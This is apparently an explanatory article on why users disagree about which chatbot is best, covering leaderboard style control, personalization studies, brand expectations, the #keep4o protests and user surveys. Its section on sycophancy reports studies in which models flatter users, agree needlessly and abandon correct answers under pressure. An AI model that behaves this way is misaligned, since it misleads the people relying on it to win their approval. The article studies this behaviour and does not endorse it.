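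Users can check for a decline by saving a few prompts and answers while the model is working well, then rerunning each prompt several times in a new session at the same effort setting. If the new session works and the old one doesn't, the fault is probably in the old session. Programmers could have learned more by sending the same prompts through Anthropic's API, which none of the three changes affected. Better results there would have pointed to Claude Code as the source of the problem.

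## Different tastes in how an answer is written

Ines and Paul may prefer different models even with the same prompt and settings, because she wants only the corrected code and he wants the reasoning too. Users have different tastes in length, formatting and tone, and in how readily an answer agrees with them.

### What the average voter likes

Arena's researchers measured the average voter's taste in order to remove it from the rankings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, called style control, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

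P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …)))

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one respect, such as length or the number of headings, and each c is the weight that voters give that difference on average. For length, z is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Estimating the weights and the models' strengths together gives strengths that compare the models as if their answers had the same style.

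Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249 per standard deviation, which is enough to turn an even contest into 56% to 44%. Lists, headings and bold text each had a weight of about 0.03 or less. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.11, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer. With all the adjustments, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS had first asked why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested, and style seems to be part of the answer. But the adjustment probably also removes some credit for real quality, because a model that works through a problem step by step writes more and makes fewer mistakes.

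Length mattered on another blind leaderboard too. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, interrupts people's conversations in its own chat application and asks them to compare the current model's answer with a rival's. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), when one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer one won 67% of the time, the shorter one won 20%, and the rest were ties. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. People also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they read the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could be the cause.

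Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emoji and tone. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except the mildly negative. They lost to very positive answers 64% of the time and to very negative ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Adjusting for tone and emoji lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

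These averages change with the setting. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects on answers from models that search the web, so in August 2025 Arena stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style by default. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which compared several sets of preference data, found that people generally favoured the more polite answer, but Arena voters did not appear to.

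Style control also applies the same style weights to every voter. If half of all voters loved tables and the other half disliked them just as strongly, the estimated weight for tables would be zero, as if no voter cared about them.

### Inferring a spread of tastes from single votes

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, let the weights differ from person to person. They used 128,317 English-language Arena votes on 105 models, cast in the summer of 2024 and between April and July 2025. For every answer they recorded 13 features, including length, tables, emoji, links and hedging, and had the model GLM 5.2 score its accuracy from 0 to 10. In simplified form, the value of an answer to a particular user is

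V = m − w × L + t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + …

Here m is the general appeal of the model that wrote the answer. L is how much the answer's errors lower its value to an average user, and is zero for a perfect score. w is how much this user minds errors compared with the average. Each x is a feature of the answer, and each t is this user's taste for that feature. The difference in V between two answers gives the probability that the user chooses one over the other, using the same formula that converts a difference in Bradley-Terry scores into a probability. The full version also lets the weights vary with the prompt, since a packing list and a proof should differ in length, and it lets the user reject both answers.

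The researchers assumed that each taste follows a bell curve across users (cut off at zero for accuracy) and estimated the middle and width of the curve, not w or t for individual users. They can estimate the width even if each person votes only once, because strong opposite tastes weaken the effect of everything else. In an invented example, one answer is more accurate by 1 logit and contains emoji, while its rival has none. If nobody cares about emoji, the more accurate answer wins 73% of the time. If half of users value emoji at +2 logits and the rest at −2, it wins 95% of the time among people who like emoji and 27% among people who dislike them, or 61% overall. "Both bad" votes also help estimate the width, since strong tastes lead more people to reject a pair in which both answers contain emoji.

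Letting tastes vary improved the predictions only slightly. A simpler formula, with the same tastes for everyone on every prompt, gave a typical held-out vote a probability of 39.3%, and the full model raised this to 40.0%. Over nearly 13,000 held-out votes, that is far more than luck would produce. A large improvement wasn't possible, because knowing that tastes vary doesn't reveal the next voter's tastes. But the estimates rest on small departures from a simple formula, and other causes can produce similar departures. If people voted more carelessly on pairs with emoji, for example, the 73% would also shrink towards 50%.

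### How widely tastes vary

Accuracy had the largest effect, mostly because voters punished bad errors. All else equal, a user with average tastes picks an answer scored 7 for accuracy over one scored 3 in 73% of cases, but picks a perfect answer over one scored 7 in only 57%.

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users put no weight on judged accuracy and that a quarter weigh it at least 1.6 times as heavily as the average. The 16% depends on the assumed distribution of weights across users. A version that allowed negative weights fitted about equally well and had 10% of users mildly preferring the less accurate answer. Another version, which sorted users into three classes, fitted better and gave 35% of them a weight near zero. The accuracy scores, which came from GLM, are also uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample, the two judges placed 81% of answers in the same band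 (low, middle or high), but Opus agreed on only 46% of the answers GLM had placed in the middle band. A user who rightly disagreed with GLM would appear not to care about accuracy.

The table uses the study's estimates to show how an answer with each feature would do against an otherwise identical answer without it. For length and bold text, it compares answers one standard deviation apart. "Strong liking" and "strong dislike" mean tastes one standard deviation above and below the average.

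| Feature | Average user | User with a strong liking | User with a strong dislike | Users who prefer the answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 60% | 67% | 52% | 9% |
| A table | 54% | 72% | 35% | 42% |
| Emoji | 52% | 75% | 29% | 46% |
| A link | 49% | 81% | 17% | 52% |
| More bold text | 51% | 58% | 45% | 41% |

The shares of people in the last column are calculated from bell curves, not counted. The taste for tables, for example, has an average of 0.16 logits and a standard deviation of 0.78, and 42% of a bell curve with those values lies below zero. Given the margin of error on the standard deviation alone, that share could be anywhere from about 35% to 44%.

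People agree most about length, and it is a factor in almost every comparison. They are much more divided on tables, emoji and links, but only 6% of answers contained a table, 11% contained emoji and 4% contained a link. Someone who hates emoji would therefore have a strong reason to avoid a model that uses them constantly, but that dislike would give them little reason to prefer either of two models that rarely use them.

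A positive tone raised an answer's win rate to only 51% on average (0.04 logits), with hardly any measurable variation between users. Arena reported a much higher win rate, 64%, for very positive answers against neutral ones. The two analyses defined tone differently, but Arena's figure is a raw win rate, so much of the advantage may come from other qualities of the positive answers or of the models that wrote them.

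### When taste changes the best model

Fradkin and colleagues tested whether such tastes change which model suits a person. They collected answers from ten models to 4,916 Arena prompts, then simulated users by drawing tastes from the estimated curves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best for the average user, but another model was best for 53% of the simulated users. Grok 4 was best for 16% of all simulated users, DeepSeek V3 for 14%, GPT-4.1 for 11% and Qwen3 235B for 10%. Two simulated users picked at random would have different best models about 71% of the time.

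Most of them would gain little by switching. Giving every user their own best model won 55% of comparisons against giving everyone Gemini. Since 47% of users kept Gemini, those who switched must have preferred their own best model to Gemini about 59% of the time. A real person would need more than 200 comparisons to establish a lead of that size.

Writing style accounts for only part of the 53%. Based only on tastes for the 13 features, the best model differed from Gemini for 27% of users. Based only on tastes for three attributes of the models, it differed for 47%: a benchmark score, whether the model reasons at length before answering, and its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). A voter comparing two short answers can't see a context window, so these tastes probably reflect qualities of the answers that the 13 features missed.

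Chance can easily hide a model's advantage on a particular prompt. The researchers had nine of the models answer 497 prompts five times each and scored every answer by the average user's tastes. Answers from the same model to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.56 logits. The models' lasting advantages on particular prompts, beyond their general strength, had a standard deviation of 0.54. The share of the variation in single answers that reflects a lasting advantage is therefore

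0.54² / (0.54² + 0.56²) ≈ 0.48

so one answer per model is about half information and half luck. Averaging five answers would raise the share to 0.82. In practice, picking the model with the best single answer found the model with the best average on the other answers for 69% of prompts.

### Matching answers to users

If users want different things, a service could choose a model for each request (routing) or tell one model what the user likes (which Fradkin and colleagues call steering). The table gives the predicted win rate of several such methods against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some rows use different subsets of the prompts.

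| Method | Answers written per request | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among ten models' answers by the prompt | 10 | 54% |
| Choose by the prompt and the user's known tastes | 10 | 65% |
| The same, with tastes learned from 40 choices | 10 | 60% |
| Choose among ten Gemini answers by the prompt and the user's known tastes | 10 | 61% |
| Choose a model in advance, from the prompt and 40 choices | 1 | 54% |
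| Tell Gemini the user's tastes | 1 | 68% |

Choosing a model by the prompt alone gains little, partly because it keeps Gemini's answer for 61% of prompts. Also considering the user's tastes gains more, but part of that gain comes from having ten answers to choose from. Ten attempts by Gemini alone gave about two thirds as large a gain, measured in logits, as answers from ten different models.

After 40 choices between pairs of answers, the simulated service had closed 58% of the gap in value between choosing by prompt alone and choosing with full knowledge of the user. It could learn this much, even though 59 votes revealed little about personal rankings of 20 models, because it learns tastes for features. A vote for an answer with a table is evidence about how much the user will like every model that often writes tables. The service also starts with the correct distribution of tastes across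 the whole population, which no real service would know exactly.

To steer the answers, the researchers turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four instructions, such as keeping answers short or leaving out emoji. Answers written for one user had no advantage, on average, when scored by another user's tastes. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, but the formula counts a link the same whether or not it works. If links were excluded from the score, steering would win 61% of the time and choosing among ten models would win 64%.

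Steering may also make models leave out important facts, which the study could not detect. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models that had been told a user likes short answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's typical answer shrank from 530 words to 152, and the share of decision-critical facts it kept fell from 96% to 89%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share fell from 88% to 70%. The models cut optional details more heavily. Fradkin and colleagues found that steering hardly changed judged accuracy, but they had told the judge to ignore length and helpfulness. A short answer could therefore still score 10, and Ines might prefer it, even if it left out an important warning that she would later need.

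All these win rates are predictions, because no one voted on the steered answers or on the choices made for users. The researchers used the same estimated tastes to make each choice and to decide whether it won, so the simulation can't reveal errors in those estimates. As a partial check, they compared the predicted ranking of the ten models with real Arena votes between those models and found a correlation of 0.71, though most of those votes were also used to make the estimates.

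The models in the sample are also old. Those that Epoch AI has rated average 131 on its capabilities index, while GPT-6 Astra scored 166. It is hard to say whether style would decide more or fewer votes between newer models. If newer models make fewer bad errors, style may decide more votes, but these models may also be better at working out from a prompt what style the user wants.

### Lasting and passing tastes

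The most serious limit is that the study treats every vote as coming from a new person, so the estimated spread can't distinguish one user who changes his mind from two users who always disagree. Paul, for example, may want a full explanation on Monday and a one-line answer on Friday, when he is in a hurry. The simulated users, by contrast, keep the same tastes on every prompt, so anything learned from their past choices stays true.

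*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated answers from up to four models to each of their own prompts. Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, compared with 1.9 points for more lists and headings.

People differed in lasting ways, most of all about length. The average weight on length was 0.23 on the researchers' scale, and the lasting differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 9% of people consistently prefer shorter answers, the same share that Fradkin and colleagues estimated from Arena. The match is so close partly by luck, since the Arena figure may include passing tastes and the PRISM figure does not. But the two estimates come from different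 people asked in different ways, and both suggest that a small minority wants less text.

For most features, though, tastes varied at least as much from one conversation to the next as between people, so perhaps half or more of the variation in the Arena study is temporary. Users would still disagree. For example, if half the variance in the taste for tables were temporary, about 39% of users would have a lasting preference for answers without them, compared with 42% if all of it were lasting. But a service would gain less by learning from past choices.

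Chen and colleagues also tested how well personal information predicts which of two answers someone will rate higher. A general model with no personal information was right 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. The gain from personal information is much smaller than the simulated rise from 53% to 60% after 40 choices, although the two studies measure different things.

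A benefit would have been hard to detect in PRISM. Participants had a median of six conversations, and the researchers' simulations showed that six are too few to measure one person's tastes reliably. The answers, from late 2023, had a median of 57 words, which left little room for tables and headings. According to *Feedback Forensics*, structured formatting was relevant in 71% of Arena pairs but only 20% of PRISM pairs. Answering the question requires an experiment in which real people use a service for several weeks and regularly choose blind between its standard answer and one fitted to their earlier choices.

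PRISM participants rated the importance of seven broad qualities, such as factual and helpful answers, but their relative priorities did not predict how they weighed length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations, however, gave length less weight in later ones. Paul will therefore probably get more from a specific custom instruction, such as "explain each step", than from a broad one like "be helpful".

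### Answers that agree with the user

Users may also prefer a model because it takes their side. Researchers call this sycophancy, which covers flattery, needless agreement and giving up a correct answer when the user objects.

Several experiments have found that people like sycophantic answers on average. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated them 9% higher in quality than less agreeable ones, and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

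More flattery does not always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a study in which 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two flattered the user to different degrees. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and people also found it less respectful and trustworthy. The flattering versions did no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable. In separate tests with two possible answers, the ordinary version matched the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, while a neutral model would match it half the time.

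The low ratings did not reflect lower reliability. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version still ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most flattering one. In a second study, 198 other people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the versions' tone as well as how much they agreed with users, so people may have disliked the way the versions disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

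Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) avoided much of that problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by giving all their versions the same instructions on tone and formatting. In one of their experiments, 500 people discussed a personal matter with three unlabelled versions: one that supported their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the supportive version, compared with the third expected if users had no preference. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

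The other 45% matter as much as the majority in explaining why users disagree. If model A's answers question people's plans and model B's endorse them, users could split in about this proportion even if both models have the same knowledge. The topic of conversation had no detectable effect on the choice, so different tasks probably don't explain the split. But each person chose only once, after short conversations, and some might have chosen differently the next day.

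The average preference does not seem to wear off quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues also assigned 1,364 people to a supportive, neutral or challenging version, or to no AI at all, for three weeks. Throughout, people using the supportive version found their conversations more helpful than people using the other two versions did, and they felt increasingly understood. Flattery that users notice can still backfire, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. When users don't notice the flattery, those who find one model more helpful may be responding partly to how often it agrees with them. Paul could check this by asking each model to assess the same lesson plan twice, in separate conversations, once as his own work and once as a colleague's.

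## Reputation, loyalty and expectations

Paul has paid for model B for months, and Ines had read that A was the leading model, so each probably began the week with a favorite. Those expectations could lead them to opposite verdicts even if they had the same tasks, settings and tastes.

### One model, three descriptions

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested this by misleading some participants about which model they were using. The researchers paid 162 people in the United States to work with one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first read a web page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For 54 people, the page described the model they really had. Another 54, the oversold group, read about a better model from the same company,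 so someone using GPT-3.5 might expect GPT-5. The last 54, the undersold group, read about a weaker one.

The descriptions changed what people expected. Before starting, the oversold group gave an average rating of 4.21 on a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, and the undersold group gave 3.96, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations (p = 0.029). On a seven-point scale of intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations (p = 0.0009). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the oversold group would rate the model's intelligence higher than a random member of the undersold group about 68% of the time.

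Everyone then did three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, writing a message to an employer, and making up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Afterwards, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised its own, which narrowed the gap between them but did not close it.

The quality of the finished work depended on the real model. GPT-5 scored each entry, and moving up one tier, such as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, raised it by only 0.14, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.276). The study therefore found no effect of the description on quality, though the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to almost 0.4.

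Morabito and colleagues also looked at what predicted changes in people's opinions of the model. The quality of a person's work barely predicted them, with correlations of −0.01 for the usefulness scale and 0.11 for the intelligence scale. Two other factors were much better predictors: whether the model had met the person's expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and how much confidence the person had gained in doing the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36). A correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation between people.

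### How much the experiment establishes

The effect on first impressions looks solid, at least for perceived intelligence. The p-values are uncorrected, and after correcting for all six comparisons between groups, the result for intelligence would still be statistically significant but the one for usefulness would not. Participants probably saw the web page before answering the first questionnaires, although a loosely worded sentence in the description of the procedure lists the questionnaires first. The rest of the paper puts the web page first, and if the questionnaires had come first, the opening gap of 0.66 would have to be due to chance, which would produce a gap that large in only about one in a thousand studies.

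The gap after use is less certain, because Morabito and colleagues report no effect size or significance test for it. With 54 people per group, a gap below about 0.38 standard deviations would not be significant. If three tasks had halved the gap in perceived intelligence, the remaining gap would have been too small to be significant.

The groups also had different models. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so two thirds of the oversold group had one of the two weakest models, and two thirds of the undersold group had one of the two strongest. If the oversold group did still give higher ratings at the end, its worse models would make the effect of the description more impressive.

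But the same imbalance makes the results on behavior harder to interpret. In the task with the initials, oversold participants sent more and shorter prompts, and their entries stayed about twice as close to the model's wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description, but people may also keep asking again because a model is bad at jokes. Comparing only users of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku would avoid the problem, since some of them saw each kind of description, but that leaves 18 people per group.

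The correlation with met expectations is strong partly because the two measures overlap. Someone who says that a model did better than expected has nearly said that their opinion of it rose. The weak correlation with quality may be partly due to poor measurement. Human raters' scores for the same entries correlated with each other at only about 0.30, as did GPT-5's scores with the human average. Scores that noisy can't correlate strongly with anything, although they were good enough to show the difference between tiers.

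All participants did the tasks in the same order, and the description seemed to matter most in the last one. This may be because expectations matter more when there is no right answer, or because their effects build up over a session. A single session can't show whether the remaining gap would last through a month of daily use.

Morabito and colleagues had each participant rate one named model, so their finding about expectations applies more directly to thumbs ratings, surveys and published hands-on tests than to Arena, which hides the models' names until after the vote. Their suggestion that the votes behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as they measure the models therefore goes too far for Arena.

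### Expecting more from a name

Most people would say Paul prefers B out of brand loyalty. He may expect better answers from B because of its name, be attached to it because he knows it well, or defend it because he has paid for it and doesn't want to have chosen badly. These causes have different remedies, and the evidence for each is uneven.

The effect of a name is the easiest to test, since a researcher can show it to some people and hide it from others. Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) did this in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, using answers to popular questions written by people and by AI, and telling half of the participants where each answer came from. Participants generally preferred the AI answers, but the preference was significantly weaker among those who knew the source. A label can therefore change how people judge the same text. The names "Claude" and "ChatGPT"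 may not change preferences between the two models in this way, because a dislike of AI writing in general would affect both equally.

Experiments with rival model names have mostly used AI judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude scored one another's answers under true labels, false labels or none. The judges rated answers 8 to 10 percentage points higher for informativeness when the answers were falsely labeled as their own. Claude's overall score fell from 60% under its true name to 18% under Gemini's. People may well react less strongly, or favor different names. Pulse Labs, a user research company, says that GPT fans often preferred answers from Google's Bard once it removed the branding, but gives no figures.

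A good test would have people compare answers from two rival models with the names hidden, shown or swapped. Suppose voters split evenly when the names are hidden and choose A 55% of the time when they see the true names. A's answers should then win only 45% of the time when the names are swapped. Detecting the difference between hidden and true names with 80% power would take about 1,600 votes in each group. Comparing true names with swapped ones doubles the difference, so about 400 votes in each group would be enough. That is a fairly small experiment, but no one seems to have published such results for people judging today's chatbots.

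### Attachment to a familiar model

The best evidence of attachment comes from the protests over GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. One user had named a companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A creative professional described the sudden loss as a huge blow to business.

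Yiwen Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the same hashtag until the end of March 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. About 22,900 of the 61,846 posts in the collection gave a reason for keeping the model. Of those, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style or answer quality, 28% the lack of an equal replacement, and only 11% personal support or a history of working together.

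Neither collection can show how common such attachment is. People used the hashtag because they wanted GPT-4o back, and a few of them posted a lot. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Yiwen Wu's came from 6,270, which averaged about ten posts each. The posts also mix attachment with taste. Of those that praised GPT-4o's style or quality, 42% also mentioned trust or a relationship.

Attachment and taste should lead to different behavior if a company offers a new model that writes just like the old one. Someone who only liked GPT-4o's style should be content with the new model, while someone attached to GPT-4o itself might still want the original. Prompting habits can also make the old model the sensible choice for a long-time user who feels no attachment to it, so researchers would have to account for them.

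Users can be angry about losing the option to use a model without thinking that it was the better model. One protester wrote that customers had "paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." In Lai's collection, 52% of the posts that used words such as "forced" also argued in terms of rights, though there were only 31 such posts. The figure was about 15% for posts with little or no language about lost choice.

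### Defending a choice already paid for

Subscribers are happier with their chatbots than other users, possibly because people talk themselves into liking what they have paid for. In an American Customer Satisfaction Index survey of 2,711 US adults, ChatGPT scored 73 out of 100 overall and 80 among subscribers, while Gemini scored 76 and 82 (*As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction*, 2026). But subscribers often get stronger models and higher limits, and people who already like a product are more likely to pay for it. Those two explanations could account for the whole difference.

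The closest experimental evidence comes from Wenbin Wu's study of choice blindness. People explained their choices between AI answers and rarely noticed when the page showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which such swaps also changed later preferences. People who came to believe they had chosen a certain face tended to choose it again, and a similar trick with political opinions shifted voting intentions. So believing that you chose something may be enough to make you like it more. But Wu's participants had no money at stake, and he did not test whether the swaps changed their later choices between answers.

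To isolate the effect of paying, researchers could recruit people who agree to buy a subscription, then refund a random half of them. Both groups would have wanted the product at that price and would use the same version. If the subscribers who got no refund rated it higher, paying would be the likely cause. Such evidence also seems to be missing for AI models, so the idea that subscribers defend their choice is plausible but untested.

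### GPT-4o against GPT-5

Within hours of GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025, users complained that it was cold, robotic and less creative, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o as an option. The complaints had several possible causes. Users had lost a familiar model and the right to choose it, their prompts suited the old one, and a fault in the automatic switcher made GPT-5 perform worse on the first day. Some complaints were about losing other models. VentureBeat quoted a Reddit user who wrote "that was my only friend" about GPT-4.5.

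An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 without knowing which was which. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two answers in each, and learned at the end which model they had favored. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5.

That majority is very weak evidence, since nobody published a count of all the votes. People chose whether to take the test and then whether to post the result. If visitors were evenly divided, but 12% of those who favored GPT-5 posted their result and 10% of those who didn't posted theirs, about 55% of the posts would favor GPT-5.

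The site was not very reliable for individuals either. Someone who prefers GPT-4o's answers 60% of the time in the long run would have a 32% chance of seeing GPT-5 win most of five rounds, a 17% chance with ten rounds and a 13% chance with twenty. A loyal GPT-4o user who saw GPT-5 win a ten-round test therefore had only a little reason to doubt their loyalty.

The more careful blind test was Surge AI's study of 850 conversations, in which evaluators preferred GPT-4o by 48% to 43%, a gap that could be due to chance. The 490 paid evaluators wrote their own prompts, talked to both models under randomized labels, and averaged about 53 minutes per conversation. They discussed personal topics, such as advice, venting and casual talk, but not science or advanced reasoning, so the result is little help in judging which model was better for code or research.

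Surge AI funded the study itself and had no obvious stake in either model. But it sells human evaluation, so it benefits when people believe that human judges notice things automatic tests miss. That may partly explain why it emphasized a narrow lead so heavily.

The evaluators did notice differences in manner. They found at least some flattery or needless agreement in 9% of cases for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5. They flagged more than half of each model's responses as robotic, though GPT-4o did clearly better, and they sometimes found it more emotionally intelligent.

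Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, reached a different conclusion about warmth. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an AI judge on their own platform scored the replies. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference easily explained by chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognizing a crisis (9.20 to 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 to 9.70). They conclude that users mistook this change for a loss of empathy.

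The scores don't establish that, because no users took part. GPT-5-mini was also not the model that had replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Typical scores were around 9 out of 10, which left little room for a warmer model to stand out. A reply can also recognize someone's feelings in a tone that the person finds cold. Surge AI's evaluators talked to the models themselves, so their view of the tone is probably closer to what users experienced.

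### Whether blinding ended the disagreement

Surge AI's evaluators disagreed even though the models' names were hidden. Two evaluators picked at random from different conversations would have favored opposite models about 41% of the time. If reputation had been the only cause of the dispute, the evaluators should have mostly chosen the same model or called a tie.

Taste probably explains some of the split. One evaluator praised GPT-4o for sounding like a friend who understood how they felt, while another found its praise unnecessary. But people's explanations for their choices are unreliable, and the evaluators wrote different prompts. No one judged the same pair twice, so chance may also explain much of the split.

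It is harder to say how much disagreement the names added, because neither blind test included a group that could see them. The #keep4o posts overwhelmingly favored GPT-4o while the blind votes were nearly even, but that difference is mainly because the hashtag attracted people who wanted the model back.

The blind tests also left out much of what those people missed. Surge AI's evaluators started new conversations through the API, where neither model had any memory of them. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year might have voted for GPT-5 in that test and still reasonably wanted to continue their old conversations with GPT-4o.

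### Polls with different winners

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each won at least one survey in 2026. Two of the surveys polled a publication's own readers. *Survey says the gulf between ChatGPT and Gemini is wider than ever* (Walker, 2026) reports the Android Authority poll, and *Claude Beat ChatGPT 2-to-1 in Reader Poll* (Harvey, 2026) reports the poll by The Neuron, an AI newsletter. The polling company YouGov ranked the tools by preference in its UK rankings (2026) and its US rankings (2026). It also measured satisfaction in both countries. *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?* (Sellers, 2026) reports the UK results, and Insurance Business' *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with* reports the US results. The last row of the table comes from the ACSI survey.

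| Who answered | Question | Winner | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android Authority readers | Preferred assistant | Gemini, 71.5% | Claude 13.5%, ChatGPT 12.8% |
| The Neuron readers | Most used tool | Claude | ChatGPT, about half as many |
| UK AI users | Preferred tool | ChatGPT, 30.0% | Gemini 11.3%, Claude 4.3% |
| US AI users | Preferred tool | ChatGPT, 33.7% | Gemini 18.2%, Claude 6.1% |
| UK current and former users of each tool | Satisfied or dissatisfied | Claude, 56.2 | Gemini 46.5, ChatGPT 46.0 |
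| US current and former users of each tool | Satisfied or dissatisfied | Claude, 59.3 | Apple Intelligence 57.7, ChatGPT 53.5 |
| Users among 2,711 US adults | Satisfaction out of 100 | Gemini, 76 | Copilot 74, Claude 73, ChatGPT 73 |

The results of the two reader polls depended on who reads each publication and who chose to vote. Android Authority's readers care about Android phones, which Google has closely integrated with Gemini. One told Walker that Gemini was the better tool because it worked with a Samsung phone, a watch and a car. That is a good reason to prefer a product, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the answers. More than 2,000 people voted, enough to measure the group's preferences precisely, but the group was unusual.

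The order is quite different in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), where 44% of US adults said they had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude.

Those figures help explain how the same company could rank ChatGPT first for preference and Claude first for satisfaction. Few people name a tool as their favorite if they have never tried it, so preference depends heavily on how many people use each one. In the US, ChatGPT had about 7.3 times as many users as Claude but only 5.5 times as many people who preferred it. Claude was therefore preferred slightly more often relative to its number of users, although the comparison is rough because it combines two surveys with different samples.

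YouGov's satisfaction score covers only people who use or have used a tool, and is the percentage who are satisfied minus the percentage who are dissatisfied. Including former users lowers the scores considerably. ChatGPT scored 66.6 among current UK users and 2.9 among former ones, while Claude scored 74.5 and 21.8. If the overall scores are averages weighted by the size of each group, about two thirds of the people rating each tool still used it, and more than half of Claude's ten-point overall lead over ChatGPT came from former users.

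DeepSeek came first among current users, with 77.2, but seventh overall, with 35.1, which implies that only about a third of the people rating it still used it. A tool can score very well among current users because the people who disliked it have left.

These users also chose their tools. People have often had to look for Claude, while Siri comes with the phone. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the survey doesn't show how this difference affects satisfaction. Claude was also more popular with office and professional workers than with drivers, cooks and shop staff (7.5% to 2.1% in the UK preference ranking), so its users probably used it for different tasks. The satisfaction scores don't show whether a typical ChatGPT user would be happier after switching to Claude.

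ACSI's different result may be partly due to chance. If 6% of its 2,711 respondents used Claude, as in Pew's survey, Claude's score is based on about 160 people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about three points either way, as large as Gemini's lead.

People who know a brand can rate it without having used it. Among Americans who had heard of each brand, YouGov found net quality scores of 17.6 for Gemini, 15.6 for ChatGPT and 10.0 for Claude, nearly the reverse of the order for satisfaction. Being unknown also lowers some scores. In the US rankings, Claude had a net accuracy score of 14.4 among all AI users but 24.3 among the 59% who had heard of it. Counting only people who had heard of ChatGPT raises its score less, from 30.3 to about 32, so roughly half of ChatGPT's lead over Claude came from people who had never heard of Claude.

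Advertising may change such ratings even when the model stays the same. Gemini's preference share in the UK rose from 7.0% in March to 11.4% in July, during a large marketing campaign. YouGov doesn't attribute the rise to the campaign. The March sample may have been little more than 100 people, which would give a margin of error of about five points either way, larger than the 4.4-point rise.

### When style gives the model away

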